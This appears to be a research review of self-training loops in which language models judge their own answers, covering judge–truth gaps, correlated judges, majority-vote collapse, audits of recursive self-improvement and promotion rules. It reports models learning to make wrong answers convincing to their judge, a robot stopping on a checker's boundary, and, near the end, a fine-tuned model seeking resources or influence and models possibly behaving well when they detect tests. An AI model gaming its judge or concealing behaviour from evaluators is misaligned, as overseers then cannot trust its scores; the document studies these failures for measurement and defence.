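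On ordinary mathematics, self-training helped less. Qi and colleagues trained the 4B model on 20,000 open-ended questions, including proofs and science problems, many of which have no answer a program could check. Its score on the MATH500 benchmark rose from 75.8% to 77.4%. They suspect that the judge couldn't tell a plausible but flawed argument from a sound one. But they had no correct answers to the training questions, so they couldn't separate this from the effect of the change in subject matter.

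## When the model being trained is also the judge, 2024–2026

The judge in Qi and colleagues' puzzle experiment accepted many incorrect solutions. A learner that trains on such verdicts can raise its score without solving more puzzles, by writing wrong solutions that the judge is more likely to accept.

### The gap between pass rate and accuracy

Let $a$ be the learner's accuracy and $p$ the judge's pass rate, the share of answers it accepts. The false-positive rate $f$ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the false-negative rate $m$ is the share of right answers that it rejects. The accepted answers are then a fraction $1-m$ of the right ones and a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones:

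$$p = a(1-m) + (1-a)f.$$

Subtracting $a$ gives the judge–truth gap,

$$p - a = (1-a)f - a\,m \;\le\; 1-a.$$

The gap is largest when the judge accepts every answer, and it then equals the share of wrong answers. A model that is right 20% of the time can look up to 80 percentage points better than it is, but one that is right 90% of the time can look at most 10 points better.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured the gap on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. In each of two rounds, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems and judged them without seeing the correct answers. Training then made accepted answers more likely than rejected answers to the same problem. Zhou turned off the model's usual reasoning before it answered, which kept accuracy near 20% and left many wrong answers for the judge to accept.

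A hidden check, not used in training, compared the model's final answers to 1,319 test problems with the official ones. On average over three runs, the share of answers the judge passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. The final gap between the two was 0.735, close to the limit of 0.79. Relative to a policy that solves every problem, the model's regret per problem fell from 0.28 to 0.06 by the judge's scores, but its true regret stayed at about 0.80.

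The judge's error rates help explain why training went this way. At the start, the judge accepted 96% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones. Correcting a wrong answer therefore raised its chance of acceptance by 31 percentage points, while making it completely convincing without correcting it would have raised that chance by 35. Learning to make wrong answers convincing was probably also easier than learning to get the arithmetic right.

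A judge that had become more lenient could have produced the same scores, so Zhou had the original, untrained model judge the new answers. On a sample of 128 problems, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after, so the answers themselves had changed. The newly accepted wrong answers were shorter on average and neatly laid out, with arithmetic errors.

In a control run, Zhou used the same algorithm and data but rewarded exact matches with the official answers. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the judge–truth gap changed by less than 1 point. The inflation therefore came from the judge's reward, not the training algorithm.

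The gap was much smaller where accuracy was high:

| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, arithmetic without reasoning | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| 8B, arithmetic without reasoning | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 4B, arithmetic with reasoning | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.89 | 0.11 | −0.04 |

The gap can be small even when the judge is poor. With reasoning switched on, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training, but there were few wrong answers to accept. Zhou describes the bound as falsifiable, which is only partly right. Since a pass rate can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed one minus the *current* accuracy. The table's version uses the accuracy before training, so it could fail if training made the model less accurate.

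Pass rates don't always inflate, even when accuracy is low. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both learner and judge, accuracy stayed flat in all five runs, while the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of them and didn't rise in the other two.

Amplification can also widen the gap without any distillation. Zhou had a small Qwen3 model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and pick one by its own judgment. Compared with taking a single program, this raised the gap from 0.20 to 0.59, but the share of chosen programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

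### Judges with the same blind spot

A natural defence is to use a different judge. Zhou used several other models, none of which had taken part in training, to score the 4B model's wrong answers to the arithmetic problems.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model's own judge | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
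| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three agreeing | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the three-judge panel's best run. Over three runs, the panel averaged 65% after training. Even in its best run, the panel, which required all three judges to agree, rejected hardly more mistakes than Llama did alone. If the judges had erred independently, the panel would have accepted 47% of the mistakes.

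Zhou's explanation is that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of all wrong answers look plausible, and each judge accepts a plausible one with probability 0.9 and any other with probability 0.1. Each judge then accepts half of the wrong answers overall. If their errors were independent, all three judges would accept the same wrong answer 12.5% of the time. In this example they do so 36.5% of the time, because they tend to make mistakes on the same answers.

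Now suppose training makes every wrong answer look plausible. A single judge accepts 90% of them, the unanimous panel accepts 73%, and a majority vote accepts 97%. As with Hugh's three copies, a majority vote does worse than a single voter when each voter is usually wrong. Zhou proves that for judges of this kind, making wrong answers more plausible can't lower the error rate of any voting rule in which an extra vote to accept never counts against an answer.

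Training against the panel with a reward that required all three judges to agree raised the share of wrong answers they accepted from 41% to 73%. A fourth judge that had no part in the reward accepted 56% of wrong answers before this training and 85% after.

The overlap between judges isn't peculiar to answers that a learner has optimised. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, convert it into an effective number of independent judges. If $n$ judges have an average correlation $\rho$ between their errors, that number is

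$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Ten judges, built from five openly available models with two prompts each, were tested on pairs of answers where the better one was known. Their errors had a correlation of 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. With that correlation, a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than 1.8. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had found that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer.

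Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another and scored them against the majority answer of 100 people. The nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge. On a second set of sentences, the vote was right 77.7% of the time and the best judge 84.2%. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong when unanimous. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

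The effective number doesn't directly predict how accurate a vote will be, because diversity among judges helps only if it doesn't lower their accuracy too much. Hossain and colleagues raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 by adding five weaker judges to six strong ones, but the majority's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The GPT, Claude and Grok panel reached 93.3% despite its small effective number.

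### Committing to an answer first

Zhou found a remedy that needs only one judge. When told to solve the problem itself and reject the learner's answer if uncertain, the Qwen3-4B judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write its own final answer before comparing the two, and to accept only an exact match. It then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, even though it could still see the learner's answer. The judge's own answers were right 97% of the time.

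The improvement has a simple bound behind it. If the judge reaches its answer independently of the learner's, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so

$$f \;\le\; 1 - (\text{the judge's own accuracy on those problems}).$$

This Qwen3-4B judge solves about 93% of the problems on its own, which puts the limit at 7%. The judge that had only been told to recompute was far above that limit, so its supposedly independent solutions must have depended on the answer it was shown. Hiding the learner's answer worked as well as having the judge commit to its own answer first.

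Zhou also took the training reward from a judge that couldn't see the learner's answer. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This stopped the inflation, but the learner's accuracy stayed roughly flat.

Some of the benefit may come from extra computation. In the experiment with Gemma as the learner, the judge that solved problems itself could use its reasoning mode and write up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge had a limit of 256. The remedy also needs a final answer that can be matched exactly, which essays and research plans don't have.

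Most importantly, the judge has to be able to solve the problem. On the coding task, making judges commit to a solution before judging lowered the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter model, but raised it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, whose solutions were mostly wrong.

This is a serious limitation for tasks beyond the overseer's ability. If a judge can solve only 5% of a set of problems, it could accept up to 95% of wrong answers without violating the bound. It would also reject most right answers, since it accepts an answer only when it has found the same one. A learner trained this way gains nothing by being right where its judge is wrong, so the judge's ability limits the learner's, much as a human's ability limits a learner that only imitates that human. Amplification could raise this limit by giving the judge help, but only if the helpers are right.

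Some tasks escape this limit because checking an answer is easier than finding it. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o judge a student model's answers to integration problems. GPT-4o itself solved 42% of the problems in a university integration contest. The student solved 50% before training on GPT-4o's verdicts and 67% afterwards. One can check an integral by differentiating it, so a judge may recognise a correct answer that it couldn't have found. The judge also saw only the final answer, so a persuasive explanation from the student couldn't influence the verdict.

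### Majority-vote self-reward

A model can also compare each answer with its other answers. In majority-vote self-reward, the model answers a question many times, and each answer earns 1 if it agrees with the most common one and 0 otherwise. This resembles committing to an answer first, except that the learner produces all the votes, so training can change the majority answer.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used this reward to train a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, taking 32 answers to each problem. At its peak, the model's accuracy on competition problems it hadn't trained on was roughly double what it had been before training. With two of three training sets, it matched the peak accuracy of a model trained on correct answers. On the third, DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy matched that model's at first,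 peaked after 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed as the reward jumped. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem.

Always giving the same answer is an optimal policy for this reward, because the model then always agrees with itself. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that correctly calculated it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose to prepare a sugar solution, then gave 0 as its final answer. The model also derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Both answers earned full reward.

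Sharpening only partly explains this collapse. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches the same conclusion as He and colleagues' theorem, that the model converges on the answer it was already most likely to give to each question. But a model that answers 0 to everything no longer gives many of those answers, including correct ones. A single answer that is rewarded on every question may be easier to learn than thousands of separate ones.

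The collapse is hard to prevent by tuning. He and colleagues varied four training settings across five kinds of self-reward, and nearly every run eventually got worse. Their most stable version of majority voting lasted about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the total probability of an answer led to very short answers, and rewarding confidence in each token led to repetition. But with only 32 or 128 training problems, majority voting didn't collapse within 600 steps, while with 512 or more it did. The small sets apparently let the model settle on an answer to each problem without changing its general behaviour much.

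The method works even though many majority answers are wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain why in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each training step adds up the updates from all the problems in a batch. The component shared by the updates from correct rewards grows in proportion to the number of problems, while unrelated errors grow only with its square root. In a batch of 256, the shared component grows by a factor of 256 and the errors by a factor of 16.

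They tested the idea by corrupting correct rewards. Reversing 20% of them at random left the expected direction of the update unchanged. Reversing the same share by a common rule, which favoured short wrong answers and penalised long right ones, reduced the update's cosine with the correct update from about 1 to 0.29. Reversing 31% by that rule made the cosine negative. As with panels of judges, errors do the most damage when they have something in common. Majority-vote errors looked nearly random by this measure in the early steps that Wilson and colleagues studied. Answering 0 to everything would instead be an error common to the whole batch.

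Training on correct labels still gave better results. After 20 steps, a model trained on its own majority votes had gained 24 points in single-attempt accuracy on a standard mathematics test, while one trained on correct labels had gained 26. When each model answered 64 times and took a vote, the self-trained model gained 3 points and the other gained 10. Self-training had mostly taught the model to give on its first attempt the answer it would have reached by voting.

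Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to delay or avoid collapse. One was to stop training when performance peaks, which requires knowing the correct answers to a small share of the problems (1% in their test). Another was to train on only the easiest third of the problems. The third was to take majority votes from the original model before training and never update them, which replaces a moving benchmark with a fixed one. This made training stable, and accuracy was about as good. However, Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model conveyed much less of the correct update than fresh labels did, despite being nearly as accurate. Slowly updating the teacher is a compromise, but *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* points out that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

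### When self-judgment improves true performance

Self-judgment has also produced gains that outside checks confirm. In the number puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a solution is much harder than checking one. Simonds and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on verdicts from its original version. With their most explicit prompt for the judge, accuracy improved by about 20%, about as much as when a program checked every answer. With each of three simpler prompts, the model learned to produce answers that the judge wrongly accepted.

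He and colleagues saw a learner recover from this kind of exploitation when their models judged their own Countdown solutions during training. The judge's accuracy dropped around step 200, as the learner began to exploit it, then recovered and settled above 50%. The true reward rose throughout.

A frozen judge is therefore not always safer than one that learns. A persuasive answer can't change majority votes recorded before training, but a frozen judge that scores new answers can have weaknesses that the learner finds during training. *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025) reports that the learner exploited the judge when it stayed fixed. Training the judge on the system's own data reduced this exploitation, and adding a little real data late in training improved the results further.

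*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes and checks mathematical proofs. For the hardest problems, it writes many proofs, checks each one 64 times and revises the best. Mathematicians graded the results and found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

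The verifier first trained on proofs that mathematicians had scored, so the model didn't learn to judge proofs from its own verdicts alone. A second verifier, also trained on expert scores, checked whether the faults the first one reported were real. Automatic labels replaced human ones only in the last two rounds, and Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgment. Without training in self-assessment, the proof writer tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the separate verifier could easily find errors.

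Self-judgment can also supplement an outside check. A coding agent learns little from a problem if all its attempts fail the tests, because every attempt gets the same reward. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) has the agent rank attempts that had the same test result and adds a small reward based on the ranking. This raised average accuracy on three benchmarks of software and command-line tasks. Random rewards of the same size didn't reproduce the gains, so the agent's rankings must have contained some information about which failed attempts were better.

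## Checking improvement against a reference that does not move, 2025–2026

Mathematicians graded DeepSeekMath-V2's competition proofs, so the evidence that it can write good proofs doesn't depend on the model's own grading. Showing that round ten of a self-training loop is better than round one requires scoring both models against an external reference, with tasks and a grader that aren't used in training and don't change between rounds. Many studies only partly meet this standard, and some claims about a loop need more evidence than a fair test of its final model.

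In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) examine the evidence for recursive self-improvement, in which the changes a system keeps should help it make further improvements. In their terms, the improver is the procedure that proposes changes, and an audit is a check outside the self-improvement loop's own choices.

In most of these loops, the teacher includes no human, so the starting benchmark here is the initial model, $A_0$. An audit of round $t$ estimates $V(A_t) - V(A_0)$, the negative of that round's term in the regret to the starting benchmark. Estimating the total regret requires auditing every round, because an audit of the final model gives only the last term.

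### A loop in which nothing improves

Suppose a loop tries 99 changes one after another, and none of them makes any difference. It scores each changed system on a fixed test set and keeps the change if the score beats the current system's. Scores contain random error, so the loop accepts a useless change whenever it happens to get the highest score so far. If the errors are independent and equally distributed, the $i$-th change has a $1/(i+1)$ chance of this, because any of the $i+1$ scores so far is equally likely to be the highest. The expected number of accepted changes is

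$$\frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1{100} \approx 4.2.$$

The loop also reports a gain, which averages $2.51\sigma$ if the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, while an audit with unbiased errors finds an average gain of zero. The false gain grows with the number of candidates the loop scores. Chen and colleagues treat this "null loop" as a reference point rather than a bound, because errors on a shared test set are usually correlated, which changes the figures.

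A loop that makes real improvements can produce results much like those of a null loop. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites the code of an AI research agent. In an eight-day run, it proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Scoring errors with a standard deviation of 0.03 could have produced that rise by themselves. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites, so the three runs averaged 4.3, close to the 4.2 expected from a null loop. The null figure should be slightly lower, because some proposals crashed and got no score. The improvement is still credible because the final agent also beat the initial one on four benchmarks that were not used to choose the rewrites.

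Other loops do seem to select mostly noise. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose model stays fixed while a loop rewrites their prompts, notes or surrounding code. They collected 100 candidate sets of instructions for a benchmark of command-line tasks and evaluated each one many times to measure how good it was. The usual selection rules, which rely on one or two attempts or on a model judge, picked the better of two candidates between 45% and 50% of the time. Better candidates did exist, but the loops didn't reliably select them. In a similar pool, the best of 100 for each task beat what luck alone would produce by about 3 percentage points.

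A null control can measure the false gain directly by running the same loop with shuffled feedback or with changes that can't help. *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights* (2026) used a related control in which a teacher model wrote advice for an agent without seeing a record of the agent's mistakes. On one benchmark, the only lesson that passed screening came from this control, and its benefit didn't reappear on new tasks. The agent scored higher there with a neutral note than with lessons from either source, although most of the tasks had scoring defects.

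### Audits that share the training judge's bias

New tasks don't help if the auditor makes the same mistakes as the judge used in training. Let $b(A)$ be the amount by which the training judge systematically overrates model $A$, and let the auditor overrate it by $\lambda\, b(A)$. If the auditor's other errors average zero,

$$\text{audited gain} - \text{true gain} = \lambda\,\big[b(A_T) - b(A_0)\big]$$

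on average. An auditor with unrelated errors has $\lambda = 0$, and the training judge itself has $\lambda = 1$.

Zhou's arithmetic experiment gives a rough estimate of $\lambda$ for a judge from another developer. After training, the model's own judge accepted 26 percentage points more of the wrong answers and Llama accepted 9 points more, which puts Llama's $\lambda$ at about 0.35. This estimate was possible only because Zhou had the official answers. In general, estimating $\lambda$ requires a grader whose errors are unrelated to the bias, such as a program that checks the property in question.

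The bias can also come from a grading program. Zeng and colleagues examined the largest gains on twelve benchmarks from rewriting agents' instructions. Many came from a quirk of the grading, such as a program that accepted only one answer format. Adding one sentence to the original instructions recovered a median of 90% of the reported gain. When the researchers repaired the grading and rescored the same agents, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. Testing on new tasks with the original grader wouldn't have revealed the problem, because $\lambda$ was 1.

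Chen and colleagues also describe a robot that went through 123 rounds of learning new skills. Each accepted change had passed trials on fresh scenes and a held-out task, but the robot never succeeded at its target task. The program that checked whether the robot had reached an object used a spherical boundary, and the robot learned to stop exactly on that boundary.

If the loop changes its own judge, scores from different rounds aren't on the same scale. One system in the review trains its evaluators along with the provers that write mathematical proofs. Its prover beat a human-engineered baseline when the system's own grader was on the scoring panel. Without that grader, the two scored about the same, at 4.03 and 4.08.

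### A better improver or an easier start

Suppose an accurate audit shows that the loop gained 0.1 in round one and 0.8 in round ten. The improver may have become better at improving the model, or the model may have reached a state from which any improver would do well. Chen and colleagues prove that no number of ordinary runs can distinguish these explanations if the model's state always determines which improver acts on it.

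In one example, models A and B both score zero. Each improver works on only one of them, and gains 0.1 if that model is A or 0.8 if it is B.

| | Gain from model A | Gain from model B |
|---|---|---|
| Early improver | 0.1 (observed) | 0.8 |
| Late improver | 0.1 | 0.8 (observed) |

The observed gains differ by 0.7, even though the improvers are equally good. Matching the models' scores doesn't help, since both start at zero.

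A swap test compares an early and a late improver by giving them identical copies of the same model and the same budget, then auditing the two successors. MetaRSI, a system that revises its own improvement procedure, passed such a test. Its revised improver gained 7.2 points and the original gained 4.9. Srikanth and colleagues ran a swap test three times per improver and got final scores of 0.780 for the self-improved agent and 0.782 for a human-engineered one. They called the result inconclusive, and more runs would have been too expensive.

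*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes swap tests in which both improvers receive the same data from those in which each collects its own, since an improver may be better at gathering experience or at using it. It also requires the new improver to produce a positive gain, because losing 1 point where the old one lost 3 is not an improvement. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) adds a control in which the improver has only its earlier knowledge, such as an old checkpoint or an old copy of its memory.

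A self-rewarding language model is both the improver and the model being improved, but these roles can be separated. The models from rounds one and ten could both judge the same answers generated by $A_0$, and checking their choices against correct labels would show which model chose better. This amounts to comparing two of Song and colleagues' generation–verification gaps.

The swap test compares how much two improvers add to the same starting model in one round, after distillation losses. It doesn't estimate the distance to the starting, current or limit benchmark, so a late improver could win while both successors remain far below the limit benchmark.

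### What 90 studies reported

To find out how common such tests are, Chen and colleagues searched for preprints up to October 2026 that mention recursive self-improvement. Ninety studies ran and evaluated a loop and used that term for their own system.

| Evidence reported | Studies |
|---|---|
| Final system tested on tasks unused for any selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Comparison with another use of the same resources | 33 of 90 (37%) |
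| At least two complete runs audited | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| Audits across rounds, where the study claimed that gains accumulate | 27 of 45 (60%) |
| Matched swap test, where the study claimed a better improver | 4 of 26 (15%) |

Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 reported some related comparison. A common one is between a loop whose improver can change and one whose improver stays fixed. This shows whether letting the improver change helps over a whole run, but the two loops soon contain different models, so it doesn't show which improver is better from the same starting point.

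Instead of retraining, a developer could use the same computation to draw many answers from $A_0$ and choose the best. This policy is a different benchmark, and a loop can beat $A_0$ in every round and still have positive regret against it.

The 60% figure is probably too high. An AI assistant did most of the coding, and a human independently coded 30 studies chosen at random. A third reader settled their 177 disagreements, siding with the human in 174. In that sample, 45% of the studies that described their own system as recursive self-improvement tested on tasks that weren't used for selection, and 14% audited repeated runs. The census also records only what papers report, so some researchers may have run checks they didn't mention.

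ECG-RSI, a loop in the census that trains a model to read heart recordings, shows why audits across rounds are useful. The model's error rate on the data used for feedback fell from 39.6% to 21.3% over three rounds. On seven outside benchmarks, the successive gains were 13.1, 3.0 and 0.4 points, and results on three of them got worse in the last round. An audit of the final model alone would have shown a large gain but not that progress had nearly stopped.

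### Three rounds beside a frozen control

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied whether self-training lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before or only makes it more reliable on problems it could. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B for three rounds and measured the starting benchmark by putting an untrained copy through the same evaluations as the trained models.

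A common test counts a problem as "expanded" if the starting model never solves it in a fixed number of attempts and the trained model solves it at least once. The untrained copy made 128 attempts at each of 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition and failed every time on 25 of them. In a second evaluation, the same copy solved seven of those 25, so the test would count 28% of them as expanded even though the model had received no training.

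All seven had exactly one correct answer in 128 attempts. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average has a 53% chance of getting no correct answers in 128 attempts. If it gets none, it still has a 47% chance of getting at least one in the next 128.

Requiring two correct answers removed all seven cases, but this repair was also misleading, because it still gave an expansion rate of 5.8% across 110 comparisons between evaluations of the untrained model. Xu and colleagues therefore pooled eleven such evaluations, for 1,408 attempts per problem, and tested whether each problem's success rate had risen by more than chance would explain. When they treated each untrained evaluation in turn as if it came from a trained model, the test detected no improvements.

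The table gives the results for separate training runs. The last column covers 22 problems that the untrained model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts.

| Training solutions | Change in accuracy (points) | Problems improved, of 60 | Rarely solved problems improved, of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own, chosen by majority vote | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 19, 4, 4 | 2, 1, 0 |
| The model's own, chosen by the correct answer | +1.8 | 11 | 2 |
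| A stronger model's, chosen by the correct answer | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 36, 37, 33 | 10, 11, 8 |

All three methods used the same stream of problems and similar amounts of data. The last two also used the same filter, so the difference between them comes from which model wrote the solutions. In Qi and colleagues' logic puzzles, correct labels clearly beat the model's own labels, but here they helped little when the model wrote its own solutions. The stronger model supplied working solutions that Qwen3-8B would rarely or never have produced.

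The experiment therefore measures regret against two fixed benchmarks. The models trained by majority vote scored close to the untrained model, and 10 to 16 points below models that had learned from the outside teacher. The experiment leaves open whether self-training can ever help a model solve problems it could not solve before. Of the ten problems that the untrained model never solved, the models taught by the outside teacher solved five and those trained by majority vote solved two, a difference that could easily be chance. The training was also short, used small updates and covered only one family of models.

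A model's average accuracy can rise even as it gets worse at many individual problems. On a separate set of 1,163 problems, chosen near the limit of the model's ability, training the model on its own correct solutions raised accuracy by 5.6 points but made it unreliable on 106 problems that it had usually solved before. In a matched comparison of evaluations without this training, the median number of such losses was eight.

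Training signals can also look good while the model fails. Xu and colleagues ran a reinforcement learning version that rewarded agreement with the majority, and all three runs collapsed into endless repetition. In one of them, the share of correct majority votes rose from 78% to 85% just before the final collapse, while the share of test answers cut off at the length limit rose from 47% to 96%.

### Rules for accepting a change

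An audit at the end of a run can reveal a false gain, but by then the loop may have built on many bad changes. A promotion rule decides in each round whether a candidate may replace the current system. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a promotion rule called REUSE, which limits false acceptances over the whole run even when the loop uses the same test set in every round.

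The difficulty is that later candidates depend on earlier test results. REUSE shows the proposer which candidate it accepted, if any, but no scores. The proposer can still learn from these decisions, but the number of possible decision sequences is limited. With $K$ candidates per round, there are $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ possible sequences with $p$ acceptances before round $t$. For $K = 8$, $t = 100$ and $p = 3$, that is about 80 million.

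REUSE divides its permitted error probability $\alpha$ among all the tests that could occur under all these histories. Each candidate in round $t$ gets

$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}\,K^{p+1}}.$$

For tasks that a system either passes or fails, the rule uses only those where the candidate and the current system get different results. If the candidate is no better, it should pass at most half of these on average. The rule allots part of $\delta_{t,p}$ to this test and the rest to a lower bound on the size of the gain.

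Suppose the two systems differ on 100 tasks, with $\alpha = 0.05$, $K = 8$ and $\delta_{t,p}$ split equally. The candidate has to win 67 of them in the first round and 89 in round 100, after three acceptances. The threshold rises because a longer search has more chances to find a candidate that suits this particular test set.

The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, every accepted change is a true improvement. It also gives a running certificate $C_t$, the sum of the lower bounds for the accepted changes, such that

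$$V(A_t) - V(A_0) \ge C_t$$

in every round. Regret to the starting benchmark is then at most $-\sum_t C_t$, so it can't be positive. The theorem gives no bound on the distance to the limit benchmark, and a loop that rejects every change satisfies it with $C_t = 0$.

REUSE compares average scores on one fixed distribution of tasks, so true improvements add up and can't cycle the way wins in rock, paper, scissors can.

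In the experiment, a language model proposed changes to a program that classifies forest cover. There were 30 runs of 200 rounds, with a test set of 2,000 examples. The table gives totals for false acceptances and averages over the runs for everything else. The true gains were measured on a separate set of 50,000 examples.

| Rule | Changes accepted per run | False acceptances in all runs | Final gain (points) |
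|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the best candidate if its score rises | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Divide the error probability equally among all tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

About 19% of the simplest rule's acceptances were false, compared with 20.7% for the worst rule in the study. The simplest rule's final program was still as good as REUSE's, so the false acceptances did little lasting harm on this task, where REUSE was mainly useful for telling which changes to trust.

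The guarantee depends on keeping the test set out of development and hiding its scores from the proposer. It covers only the score used in the test, so if a model judge assigns that score, REUSE could certify a long series of changes that only make wrong answers more convincing.

### Comparing two versions with the same judge

An imperfect judge may still be good enough to compare two versions of a model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) argues that if the same judge scores both versions, its biases cancel in the difference, so it needn't be more capable than the models. Kaplan checked this by sampling each of 40 model configurations twice on the same questions. The two samples differed by 0.6 percentage points on average, and only two of the 40 pairs differed by more than chance would usually explain.

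Cancellation works exactly if the judge adds the same amount to both scores. If the judge instead has constant error rates, the difference shrinks. With false-positive rate $f$ and false-negative rate $m$, a change in accuracy from $a_1$ to $a_2$ changes the pass rate by

$$p_2 - p_1 = (1-m-f)(a_2-a_1).$$

With the error rates of Zhou's untrained judge, $f = 0.65$ and $m = 0.04$, a true gain of 10 points would appear as a gain of about 3. The measured change would still be in the right direction, but a small test could easily miss it.

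The biases don't cancel if training changes how often the judge is wrong, as it did in Zhou's experiment. This case is the coupled audit with $\lambda = 1$. Comparing two samples of the same model can't reveal the problem, because both samples get the same bias. Kaplan's argument is stronger for the changes he studied, which came from training on medical and financial advice rather than on a judge's scores.

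He also chose his benchmark carefully. He trained Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers, some of them subtly harmful, and compared it mainly with a copy trained on correct answers to the same questions. This separates the effect of the harmful answers from the effect of further training, which a comparison with the original model would have combined.

Kaplan acknowledges that a judge can't detect a change that falls entirely within its blind spots or that no question covers. The test conditions can also hide a change. When it reasoned before replying, the model trained on medical answers that were three-quarters harmful sought extra resources or influence for itself about as often as the copy trained on correct answers. With reasoning switched off, its share of acceptable replies was 30 points lower.

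A model that recognises tests is harder to deal with, because it could behave well whenever it detects one. Two judge models rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like a test. The models studied changed no less on the more obvious questions, which suggests that they weren't deliberately hiding anything. Kaplan suggests drawing questions unpredictably from real use and reading the model's internal activations, but he didn't try either against a model that deliberately conceals a change.
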